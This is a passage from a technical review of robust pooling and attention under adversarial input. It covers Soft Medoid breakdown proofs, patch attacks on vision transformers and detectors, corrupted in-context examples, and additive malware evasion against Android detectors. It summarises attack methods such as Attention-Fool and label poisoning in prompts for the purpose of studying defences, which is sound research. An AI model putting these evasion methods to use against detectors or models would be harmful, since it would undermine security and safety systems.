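For 0, 1, 2 and 100 with $T=10$, the calculation is short:

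| Element | Summed distance to the others | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | −10.3 | 29.0% |
| 1 | 101 | −10.1 | 35.5% |
| 2 | 101 | −10.1 | 35.5% |
| 100 | 297 | −29.7 | 0.0000001% |

The weighted average is about 1.06, compared with a mean of 25.75. If we keep the softmax and the temperature but score each number by its own size, the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, the outlier takes 99.98 per cent of the weight, and the result is about 100. Both rules use the same exponential, so the vulnerability comes from what the score measures. An attacker who moves one element can raise its size-based score as much as they like, but moving it away from the majority lowers a score based on summed distances, because that score includes a term for every other element.

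Huber's 1984 paper also covers closely related estimators that average over all possible locations $\theta$ with weights $\exp\{-\sum_i\rho(x_i-\theta)\}$. With $\rho(r)=|r|/T$, the estimator is the one-dimensional Soft Medoid, except that it averages over every point on the line instead of only the elements. Huber's result gives this estimator a breakdown point of one half.

### Why the outliers need half the set

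Geisler and colleagues illustrate their proof with a simplified case in which all the clean elements are at 0 and all $m$ outliers are together at a distance $p$. Grouping the outliers is best for the attacker, because separating them would increase their summed distances and so reduce their weights.

Each outlier is at distance $p$ from the $n-m$ clean elements and at distance 0 from the other outliers, so its summed distance is $(n-m)p$. For a clean element it is $mp$. The ratio of their weights is therefore

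$$\frac{a_{\text{outlier}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(n-2m)\,p}{T}\right)$$

If the outliers are a minority, $n-2m$ is positive and the ratio shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows. The outliers' contribution to the average is roughly their distance times their weight. The distance grows only linearly while the weight shrinks exponentially, so the contribution tends to zero. If the outliers make up exactly half of the set, the exponent is zero, all the weights are equal, and the average is $p/2$, which grows without bound.

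The temperature controls how fast the decline is, but no finite temperature can change the sign of the exponent. The breakdown point is $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, the same as the median's, and tends to one half as $n$ grows.

In the full proof, the clean elements lie at different places, but the distances between them are fixed and become negligible as $p$ grows. The paper also proves a more general lemma, which shows that even a loose approximation to the medoid or the geometric median keeps the same breakdown point if its result grows more slowly than $p$.

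Calculating all pairwise distances requires a lot of compute. The median CAMELYON16 slide, with 5,137 tiles, has about 13 million pairs. To reduce this computation, Geisler and colleagues proposed the Soft Median in their 2021 follow-up. It scores each element by its distance from the coordinate-wise median, so it needs only one distance per element, and it has the same breakdown point. For 0, 1, 2 and 100 at $T=10$, it gives 1.03.

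### How far a minority can still push

Fairly close outliers distort the Soft Medoid the most. Replacing the 100 in the example with a number near 7 raises the result from 1.06 to 1.75, because such a number is close enough to keep some weight and far enough away for that weight to shift the result noticeably.

In the simplified case from the proof, with ten elements and $T=10$, the largest possible shifts are:

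| Outliers among ten | Most harmful distance | Shift of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit |

These shifts scale with the temperature, so nearby outliers can move the result more when the temperature is high. At $T=100$, four outliers at a distance of 1,000 have practically no effect, but at a distance of 10 they move the result to 3.5, not much better than the plain mean of 4. Geisler and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 50 normally distributed points. At high temperatures, the Soft Medoid was less biased than the medoid when the outliers were very distant, because it averaged the clean points, but more biased when a large share of the points were nearby outliers.

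A bounded shift can still change a prediction. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma for a model that compares an image's vector with one vector per class, all of length 1. If the best class outscores the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$, no shift of up to $\gamma/2$ changes the prediction. With scores of 0.30 and 0.20, for example, the prediction stays the same for any shift of up to 0.05.

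The bound in the Soft Medoid's breakdown proof is far too loose for this purpose. It allows a shift of up to $n+1$ times the distance from the clean result to the farthest clean element, and for the median slide that factor is more than 5,000. If a network limits every value to a length $V$, any weighted average can shift by at most $2V$, which is a much tighter bound. Geisler and colleagues themselves call their bound loose, and in the 2021 paper they warn that an optimal breakdown point does not prove robustness to attack and that their defence can give a false sense of security.

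### A majority of the weight

In a graph, some links count for more than others, so Geisler and colleagues extended the Soft Medoid to elements with given weights $b_i$:

$$z=c\sum_i s_i\,b_i\,x_i,\qquad s_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j b_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\right)$$

The constant $c$ rescales the combined weights so that they add up to the sum of the $b_i$. The given weights appear in the exponent so that heavier elements have more influence on where the centre lies, and in the average so that the result approaches the ordinary weighted mean at high temperature.

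The guarantee now holds as long as the outliers have less total weight than the clean elements. The unweighted proof applies if we treat an element of weight 3 as three copies of an element of weight 1. If we use the attention weights as the $b_i$, the guarantee fails once outliers hold half of the attention, even if there are few of them.

If 0, 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.2 and the 100 has a weight of 0.4, the ordinary weighted average is 40.6 and the weighted Soft Medoid is 1.13 at $T=2.5$. This temperature is as sharp as $T=10$ was before, because the weights now add up to one instead of four. If the small numbers have weights of 0.1 each and the 100 has a weight of 0.7, the ordinary average is 70.3 and the weighted Soft Medoid is 100.0. The robust rule makes the damage worse here because the 100 holds most of the weight, so the rule treats the three small numbers as the outliers.

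An attacker reaches that point easily if the scores have no tight limit. A limit on the scores restores part of the guarantee. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the outliers need at least a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2B}}$$

of the elements to hold half the weight. This is 12 per cent for $B=1$ but only 0.25 per cent for $B=3$, or 13 tiles on the median slide. The robust average adds little unless the limit is tight, and a tight limit dilutes a single tumour tile.

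### Weights from agreement

Liu and colleagues derive weights from agreement instead. Their system makes 32 randomly altered versions, or views, of an image and computes a vector for each. A view's score is its average similarity to the views most like it, four by default, and a softmax over these scores weights the views' predictions. Suppose $M$ of the $V$ views are consistent and score at least $a$, while the outliers score at most $b$, with $a>b$. At temperature $\tau$, the outliers' total weight is then at most

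$$\frac{V-M}{M\,e^{(a-b)/\tau}+V-M}$$

With 24 consistent views, 8 outliers, a gap of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, the outliers together receive at most 4.3 per cent of the weight, compared with 25 per cent under equal weights. The same formula describes how outliers dominate ordinary attention, except that here the consistent views have the higher scores.

The theorem assumes that outliers score lower than good views. Random failures probably would, since they tend to differ from one another as well as from the good views. But five identical outliers would violate the assumption, even though they make up only 16 per cent of the 32 views, because each has a similarity of 1 to its nearest neighbours, the highest score possible. The Soft Medoid does not need this assumption because it compares each element with the whole set, so a few outliers gain little weight by resembling each other.

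In tests on a collection of texture images, the system's accuracy under attack rose from 10 per cent with one view to 47 per cent with four, then stayed about the same up to 32. The experiment varied only the number of views, so the gain may come from averaging itself rather than from the agreement weights.

### When the minority carries the signal

One tumour tile makes a slide positive, so replacing a single tile of a healthy slide with a tumour tile changes the correct label. If a pooling rule's output barely changes when any single tile is replaced, it gives nearly the same output for both slides, and the rest of the network has almost no information to distinguish them.

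In the slide with 12 tumour tiles among 1,026, again with a single coordinate that is 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, a tumour tile's summed distance is 1,014 and a healthy tile's is 12. At $T=10$, each tumour tile has about $e^{-100}$ times the weight of a healthy one. Raising the temperature increases the tumour tiles' combined weight, but only towards the 1.2 per cent they have in the plain mean. Attention can give them nearly all the weight because its score function is trained to recognise them. The Soft Medoid's weights depend only on distances, so 12 tumour tiles and 12 equally distant tiles of ink get the same weight.

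At $T=1{,}000$, the tumour coordinate of the pooled vector is 0.004 instead of 0. A later layer might amplify this difference, and a classifier could detect it if every healthy tile gave exactly 0. But real healthy tiles vary, and a difference this small would easily disappear in the variation.

Hampel stated that robust methods describe the bulk of the data and do not suit every problem. The survey's example is average income, where a few very large values are real and should count toward the average. Its only advice for such cases is to take great care with the tails "and otherwise hope and pray".

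Hampel's general advice was to set outliers aside for separate treatment and have the computer program report them. For a tissue slide, this would mean using a robust average for the tissue as a whole and separately processing the tiles that the average suppresses. That separate process would still need to distinguish tumour from ink. Two later transformer designs, kernel density attention and median-of-means attention, also build on robust statistics. The Soft Medoid was tested on graphs, where lower temperatures increased robustness but somewhat reduced accuracy.

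## Attack experiments: one altered element against a trained model

In theory, one element dominates a softmax average once its score is far enough ahead of the others. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) tested in *Give Me Your Attention* whether an attacker can create such a lead in the trained vision transformers of the time by changing a few pixels. Their attacker has full knowledge of the network's weights and gradients (white-box access) and can change only one small square of the image, but can fill it with any pixels.

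In these networks every image patch has its own query, so the network computes a separate softmax average for each patch. One patch dominates completely when it receives nearly all the weight in nearly every average.

### How far one element has to move

Lovisotto and colleagues began with an artificial attention layer. Its inputs are $n$ random $d$-dimensional vectors whose coordinates have mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The layer multiplies each vector by $-w$ to get its query and by $w$ to get its key. The attacker may change one vector by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, and succeeds if that vector receives at least 0.99 of the attention from at least 95 per cent of the queries. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked fell as the weights $w$, the dimension $d$ or the mean $\mu$ grew.

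We can see why by working out the gain in score. If the attacker lowers every coordinate of the vector by $\varepsilon$, its score rises, averaged over the queries, by

$$w^2\,\mu\,\sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon$$

With $w=1$, $\mu=1$ and $d=64$, a change of 1 in each coordinate adds 8 points. Doubling the weights multiplies the gain by four, and quadrupling the dimension doubles it. When $\mu=0$, the average gain is zero because the altered key moves closer to some queries and farther from others. A large mean separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters, so one key can move toward all the queries at once.

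Trained models seem to meet all three conditions, and the evidence is clearest for large weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the first layer of a base-size transformer, it was 0.8 before training. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe. In the sixth layer, it was only 4.8 and 28.7. The dimension is large by design. The evidence for uncentred inputs is less direct. The layers contain trained offsets that can shift the mean, and plots of keys and queries from real images show separate clusters.

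A large singular value means that some direction produces extreme scores, but a patch of pixels may not be able to reach that direction. DeiT-B has much larger singular values than ViT-B, yet it resisted the attacks better.

### Why ordinary attacks neglect the weights

An attacker can move a pooled vector by changing the values or by changing the attention weights. For small changes, the two effects add up:

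$$\mathrm{d}z=\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{d}v_i+\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{d}a_i$$

Lovisotto and colleagues found that in the first six layers of trained transformers, the median gradient through the weights was only about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Over 100 images, the ratio stayed between 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight layers and reached 0.10 to 0.47 in the twelfth, depending on the model.

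The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classification error. With gradients like these, it acts almost entirely through the values, because saturation leaves a patch with little weight almost no signal to raise its score.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore also tries to raise the patch's average score across queries. It uses the scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not shrink with the attention weight. A variant uses only the query of the class token, the vector used to make the prediction. The attack combines scores across heads and layers with a smooth maximum, so it can concentrate on the heads whose attention is easiest to shift to the patch.

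Attention-Fool first rescales the queries and keys so that scores from different heads are comparable. When the attack skipped this step, ViT-B still classified 81.6 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 3.1 per cent under an attack with no attention term. Someone who tried only the version without rescaling could have concluded that attention was very hard to fool.

### One patch among 196

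In their main test, Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner of each of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The square covers one of a transformer's 196 patches, or 0.5 per cent of the image. In the two models with "384" in their names, which take larger images, it covers 0.17 per cent. Both attacks use 250 steps with momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, and its last column uses the class-token variant.

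| Model | No attack | Attack on classification error | Same attack with attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Altering one patch reduces ViT-B's accuracy to nearly zero, but the attention term accounts for only the last 3 points of the drop. Adding momentum to the ordinary attack had already lowered accuracy from 13.5 to 3.1 per cent. The attention term has the largest effect on ViT-B-384, where it lowers accuracy by 11 points, and almost none on DeiT-B-384. On DeiT-B, the variant that targets all queries made the attack slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 19.3 per cent.

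The comparison with ResNet50, a convolutional network without attention, also depends on where the adversarial patch is. In the centre of the image, the patch reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 31.1 per cent, while ViT-B's stayed near zero. A convolutional network builds its representation of an image from local neighbourhoods, so a corner is a poor place to attack it, whereas attention connects every input patch to every other. Shrinking the adversarial patch to 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the area of one input patch, raised ViT-B's accuracy to 50.1 per cent.

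In a separate test, the attacker tried to make the model assign images to one chosen class. With ViT-B, the ordinary attack succeeded on 42.7 per cent of images, and adding the attention term raised this only to 43.6 per cent. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two goals need a different balance in this setting. The targeted attack may also be harder because drawing attention away from the rest of the image can make the correct class lose, but the patch must also contribute a suitable value to make a particular class win.

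*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar attack at the same time. It alters the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, and its attention term uses the weights after the softmax. On 2,500 ImageNet images, adding this term to the classification loss lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1 to 19.0 per cent, but only with a correction for conflicts between the two gradients. Without the correction, accuracy was 63.5 per cent. When Lovisotto and colleagues used this loss in their own setup, ViT-B's accuracy was 17.5 per cent, far higher than with a loss on the scores before the softmax. This fits their argument that the softmax hides the weakness from gradient attacks. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defences, still explains patch attacks as inflating the attention to the patch and so steering the class token.

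The most useful result in *Patch-Fool* concerns the kind of change the attacker can make. The small transformer DeiT-S and the convolutional ResNet-50 swap places depending on the limits:

| Change allowed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, each pixel value by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One patch, no limit on pixel values | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
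| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The transformer is less robust than the convolutional network when the attacker can change one element heavily, but more robust when changes are faint or scattered. The theory of softmax averages would suggest this, because an element dominates the average only when its score is much higher than the others. A general claim that transformers are more or less robust than convolutional networks therefore means little unless it specifies the attack.

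### Capturing a detector's attention

A patch can lower accuracy by drawing most of the attention weight to itself or just by contributing a harmful value, and the fall in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Lovisotto and colleagues found some successful attacks that barely changed the last layer's attention. Their experiments with DETR came closer to separating the two effects. DETR is an object detector in which a convolutional backbone turns the image into a grid of at least 625 tokens, which a transformer then processes.

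The test placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the top left corner of each of 100 images from the COCO collection, covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100, measured how well the model found and labelled objects. The evaluation excluded boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so any drop in the score came from objects elsewhere.

In some runs, the only objective was to make the detector miss objects. In others, it was to raise the scores that one token received in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output. The names in the table refer to the backbone, and "DC5" marks versions with a finer grid of at least 2,500 tokens.

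| Backbone | No attack | Output attacked | Attention attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, DC5 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

With the plain ResNet-101 backbone, capturing attention in one layer was enough to suppress nearly all detections. Adding the output goal, which could have made the token's value more harmful, did not strengthen the attack. In the other three detectors, combining the two goals did more damage than either alone, so the captured token's value seems to have mattered as well. With a smaller patch of 48 by 48 pixels, attacking attention alone was no better than attacking the output on ResNet-50, and was worse on its DC5 version.

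A further check replaced the targeted token with its version from the clean image and left the rest of the attacked image unchanged. After the attention-only attack on the plain ResNet-101 detector, this brought precision back up from 2.1 to 50.7, which is the best evidence in these experiments that a single element can disable a trained model. After the attack on the output, the same replacement raised precision only from 31.8 to 33.4, because that attack had spread its effect over several tokens.

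Replacing the token restores both its weight and its value, so the check does not fully separate their effects. The attention-only runs also let the value change along with the score, and Lovisotto and colleagues suspected that large backbone outputs make the first layer especially fragile. The altered token may therefore have had a value far from the others as well as a high score. A cleaner experiment would keep the altered score and restore only the value.

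### Attacks that change every element

Multiple instance learning seems a natural setting for a one-element attack, since a single tile can decide a slide's label. The closest experiment is in *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2022), which uses bags of images. A bag of handwritten digits, for example, is positive if it contains a 9. The paper found that most attention weights in the model of Ilse and colleagues were close to zero, so one version of its attack computes a perturbation from the gradient of the most heavily weighted instance alone. But it adds that perturbation to every instance in the bag.

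On the digits, this version lowered the accuracy of Ilse and colleagues' model, originally 95.2 per cent, by 20.8 points. A version that averaged the gradients of all instances lowered it by 22.4 points. For the gated model, the drops were 36.4 and 49.6 points. On other image collections the order was sometimes reversed, but averaging did better overall. Calculus predicts this advantage because the effects of making the same small change to every instance add up, so the average gradient gives the best direction. The experiment shows that these models are easy to fool, but it does not measure the effect of altering a single tile.

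Whole-image attacks can also concentrate attention. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) studies attention maps as explanations of a prediction. The attack searches for a small change to the whole image that alters the map as much as possible, and it discourages changes in the prediction. In one of the paper's illustrations, from a transformer trained from scratch on a small ImageNet subset, the perturbation collapses the attention onto a single patch.

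How much an attacker can change an attention map depends partly on how low the map's entropy can go. Entropy, $-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$, is zero when one element has all the weight and $\log n$ when all weights are equal. Suppose that no input can push a layer's entropy below some minimum. Raising this minimum rules out some maps and allows no new ones, so the largest possible change cannot increase, and it falls to zero when the weights are forced to be equal.

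For 196 patches, an entropy floor of 3.33 would keep any one patch from getting more than half the weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues also cite an estimate that the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as the combined query and key matrix gets larger. Lovisotto and colleagues found that training had greatly enlarged this matrix, so the two papers suggest the same source of weakness.

The collapse is one example, and the average effect was much milder. In the standard softmax model, attention was almost even before the attack, with a mean entropy of 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27. The attack changed the final layer's map by an average of 0.14 on a scale that runs to about 2, on which a full collapse from an even map would score about 1.4. If a change of 0.14 fell on one patch of a perfectly even map, that patch's share of the weight would rise from about 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

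*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the idea that spread-out attention is harder to attack. They sorted medical images into five groups by how many tokens each output attended to on average. Groups with more spread-out attention lost less accuracy in locating abnormalities under attack. This is only a correlation, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the abnormality. Their supporting algebra gives an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs, but proving that spread-out attention is safer would require a lower limit.

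Evenly spread attention is hardly safe for a model that relies on telling elements apart. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors with a whole-image change of at most 8/255 per pixel value, too faint to notice. Like Lovisotto and colleagues, they worked on the scores before the softmax because they found the gradients through the weights too weak. Their attack doesn't use the detector's output. It pushes the scores at detected objects towards one of four targets: all equal, in reverse order, randomly shuffled, or with a single peak on the least relevant token.

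All four targets left DETR with a precision below 3, and the most effective reduced it from 42.1 to 0.97 on COCO's 5,000 validation images. The detector failed even with equal scores, where no token dominates, so capture by one token is only one way to break attention. The perturbation also changes the backbone's output across the whole image, so damaged values may account for part of the drop in precision.

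The attack also reduced the score of the detector DINO, with a Swin-L backbone, from 56.8 to 1.44. DINO uses deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few positions, computed from the query itself. No token is available to every query, so one altered token cannot draw attention from all of them. Jayasundara and colleagues describe an earlier patch attack that gets around this by first changing the positions that nearby queries attend to. Limiting each query to a few positions therefore prevents the simplest one-element attack but does not make the detector robust.

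### From worst cases to ordinary inputs

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful input exists. For ViT-B, changing one patch was enough to produce such an input for 999 of 1,000 images. This result does not measure how likely an ink mark, a reflection or a dead sensor is to have the same effect. Fu and colleagues note that their noisy patches look like the damage a faulty sensor might cause, but an optimiser chose the pixels over 250 steps, unlike the pixels a faulty sensor would produce.

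Two comparisons suggest that optimised attacks can do far more damage than arbitrary changes. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, a random search without access to gradients left ViT-B at 49.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the full attack. In the digit bags of Zhang and colleagues, random noise lowered the score of Ilse and colleagues' model by 4.4 points, about a fifth of the drop from the best per-bag attack. Neither comparison measures the effect of ordinary faults.

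However, attackers do not always need full access. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) used techniques developed for convolutional networks to design realistic patches, then tested them on four transformers that classified whether an image contained a person. The patches succeeded between 40 and almost 100 per cent of the time, and the researchers attribute much of this range to differences in pretraining. The results make patch attacks a practical concern, but the tests measured wrong answers rather than attention, so they do not show that the patches caused errors by dominating attention.

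A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. DeiT-B-384 kept about 40 per cent accuracy under Attention-Fool, but a stronger attack might lower that figure. The accuracy of the smaller DeiT-T fell from 19.8 per cent under the ordinary attack to 1.5 per cent when the attacker added momentum.

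## Pooling rules compared when noise or hostile content is added

Attention pooling can fail badly when an attacker optimises the input against it, but it often beats simpler rules when the extra content is merely irrelevant. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) gives a theory of the second case. It divides $N$ vectors into $k$ signal vectors, on which the correct answer depends, and $N-k$ distractors, on which it does not. The ideal pooled vector minimises the mean squared distance to the signal vectors, so it is their average, with a weight of $1/k$ on each signal vector and zero on each distractor.

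Mean pooling reaches this ideal only if there are no distractors or their average equals that of the signal vectors. Maximum pooling reaches it only if there is a single signal vector and it has the highest value in every coordinate. Mean pooling tends to get worse as distractors are added, and maximum pooling tends to get worse as signal vectors are added, so neither suits a task in which the proportion of signal vectors varies from one input to the next.

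### What the scores have to achieve

Attention pooling can come close to the ideal at any proportion if its scores separate the two groups. Let $M$ be the gap between the lowest signal score and the highest distractor score, $D$ the gap between the highest signal score and the lowest distractor score, and $\epsilon$ the spread among the signal scores. Brothers proves that the weight $a_i$ of each signal vector satisfies

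$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{\epsilon}+(N-k)e^{-M}}\ \le\ a_i\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-\epsilon}+(N-k)e^{-D}}$$

As $M$ grows and $\epsilon$ shrinks, both sides approach $1/k$. With 128 vectors, 4 of them signal, and a spread of 0.5, each signal vector gets between 17 and 36 per cent of the weight at $M=8$ (the ideal is 25), and the 124 distractors together get at most 1 per cent. At $M=2$, the distractors could together get up to 81 per cent.

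The scores also depend on the query. Brothers recommends using one of the signal vectors as the query, such as the one representing the agent the network controls, because similar vectors tend to have large dot products. A single trained query is the same for every input, so it may fail if the signal varies between inputs.

### Tests with distractors

The main test used a million sets of 128 random points with 16 coordinates each. One point in each set carried a trained marker, and a 12-layer transformer had to predict the average position of that point's $k$ nearest neighbours. The neighbours were the signal and the other points were distractors. The table gives the mean squared error for each way of pooling the transformer's output.

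| Neighbours $k$ | Mean | Maximum | Class token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.102 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 0.000 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

For $k$ up to 16, the network with mean pooling did no better than always guessing the average of the whole set. Max pooling's results varied widely between training runs. The class token did poorly too, although it also uses softmax attention. According to Brothers, the class token differs from the proposed rule mainly in its query, so softmax alone can't explain the rule's advantage.

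The advantage also depends on the network. In smaller tests with 32 points, the maximum was slightly better than attention when the points had 64 coordinates and only one or two neighbours mattered. Wider networks reduced the error for most methods. In a deeper network, no method was clearly best. With four neighbours, the error was 0.014 for attention, 0.007 for the maximum and 0.006 for the mean. A network with enough capacity may be able to do much of the filtering before it pools.

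Brothers then tried the four rules in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In one game, a predator chased three prey among obstacles that had no effect on play. As the number of obstacles grew, the final reward fell by 77 per cent with mean pooling, 70 per cent with a class token, 61 per cent with the maximum and 51 per cent with attention.

Results on the puzzle game BoxWorld show how much maximum pooling depends on the way the input encodes the signal. The player has to open boxes in the right order to reach a gem, which is a white pixel with the highest possible value in every colour channel. When the network received only the relevant objects, it learned best with maximum pooling. When it received every cell of the grid, most of them empty and light grey, maximum pooling was the worst of the four rules and attention was the best.

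Differences were smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, attention with a query from the four central patches classified 61.2 per cent correctly, compared with 60.6 for the maximum and 59.6 for the mean. With a query from a corner patch, where the object seldom appears, accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent. A query averaged from all the patches worked as well as one from the central patches, although Brothers had argued that an averaged query is vulnerable to distractors.

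### Misleading examples in a prompt

Distractors can also carry wrong information. In in-context learning, a model works out a task from labelled examples in its prompt, and some of those labels may be corrupt. An attacker might, for example, insert the phrase "James Bond" into film reviews and label each one positive regardless of its content. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, with linear attention, which weights examples by their raw scores instead of applying a softmax. The paper proves that a one-layer model with linear attention copes with such outliers if less than half of the examples are outliers and the prompt is long enough.

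Another experiment on synthetic data included softmax attention. The models had three layers with one attention head each, and the outliers were at random positions in the prompt. The task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of outlier examples | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 90.7% |
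| 70% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 67.8% |

The exponential in softmax plausibly explains the difference. If the network learns to take 5 points off the score of any example that contains the outlier pattern, softmax divides that example's weight by about 150 relative to the others, however well it otherwise matches the query. Linear attention only subtracts a fixed amount from the weight. When the outliers were next to the query and made up half the examples, softmax attention was still 99.3 per cent accurate, while Mamba fell to 82.7 per cent because its gating favours nearby examples.

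However, Li and colleagues also put outliers with random labels into the training prompts, so the models could have learned that such examples were uninformative. A model trained without corrupt examples might do much worse.

### Why attacks give the opposite result

In both sets of tests, the irrelevant content came from a fixed source that resembled the training data, so the network could learn to give it low scores. Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker instead designs a patch after training so that it gets a high score. This patch is also a distractor under Brothers' definition, because the correct label does not depend on it, but it makes $M$ negative.

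In the earlier example, with 4 equally scored signal vectors, 124 distractors and $M=8$, an attacker could replace one distractor with an element that scores 10 points above the signal. That element would take 99.98 per cent of the weight. The error bound would still hold, but it would allow the signal almost no weight. The theorem covers any number of distractors, but its guarantee is useful only if they all score well below the signal. An ink smear unlike anything in the training slides might or might not score that low.

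### Malware that can only add content

An attacker trying to get malware past a detector has to keep the malicious code working, so the usual approach is to leave it in place and add harmless-looking material around it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studies this problem for Android apps. The detectors receive a set of text strings for each app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The median app has 199 strings, and the attacker adds more by transplanting code from harmless apps.

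Many existing detectors use sum pooling without being designed to. They represent an app as a list of zeros and ones marking which known strings it contains. The first layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies this list by a matrix, which amounts to adding one trained vector for each known string in the app.

Added strings can defeat sum pooling in two ways. The first, which Herzog and colleagues call cancellation, occurs when the strings' vectors contain negative numbers that offset the evidence of malware. In DeepDrebin, an established detector, coordinates that indicate malware were active 28 per cent of the time before an attack and 13 per cent afterwards. The second way, which the paper calls accumulation, can occur even without negative numbers, when many small contributions build up in the coordinates that the classifier treats as signs of a harmless app.

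Maximum pooling prevents cancellation. If $r(S)$ is the pooled vector of an app's strings $S$ and the attacker adds the strings $A$, then in every coordinate $m$

$$r(S\cup A)_m=\max\{r(S)_m,\ r(A)_m\}\ \ge\ r(S)_m$$

Adding a string can only raise a pooled coordinate or leave it the same, provided the network encodes each string separately. If the strings first passed through attention layers, the added string could change the vectors of the original ones before pooling, and a coordinate could fall.

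The classifier that follows the pooling can still undo this protection. Suppose an app's pooled vector is (3, 1), where the first coordinate indicates malware and the second a harmless app, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first. The result is 2, so the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker adds a string with the vector (0, 5), the maximum becomes (3, 5). The first coordinate is unchanged, but the larger second coordinate lowers the result to −2.

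The classifier therefore has to be monotone too, meaning that raising any coordinate never lowers its output. Herzog and colleagues use maximum pooling followed by a weighted sum with no negative weights. This combination guarantees that adding a string can't lower the malware score.

They tested the design on 224,965 Google Play apps. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. A general text encoder turned each string into a vector, so the detectors in the table could also use strings that first appeared after training. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives the share of detected malware that the strongest attacker got past the detector.

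| Pooling | Classifier | F1 without attack | Evaded under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Ordinary | 37.8 | 100% |
| Maximum | Ordinary | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Sum | Monotone | 36.3 | 0% |
| Maximum | Monotone | 38.4 | 0% |

The strongest attacker knew the whole model and could add up to 100 code fragments, choosing at each step the one that lowered the malware score most. Maximum pooling alone barely helped against this attacker, but it helped against weaker ones. An attacker who added random fragments evaded the ordinary detector 91.9 per cent of the time with sum pooling and 46.9 per cent with maximum pooling. With a monotone classifier, sum pooling was just as safe as maximum pooling, because the string vectors in these detectors contain no negative numbers. Maximum pooling gave a slightly better F1.

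The zeros follow from the mathematics, so a cleverer attacker who can only add content would do no better. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious code. Also, if a monotone detector misclassifies one harmless string as malware, nothing else in the app can lower the score. In pathology, if such a detector misclassified an ink smear as a tumour, the slide would be labelled positive however much healthy tissue surrounded the smear.

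### What monotonicity costs

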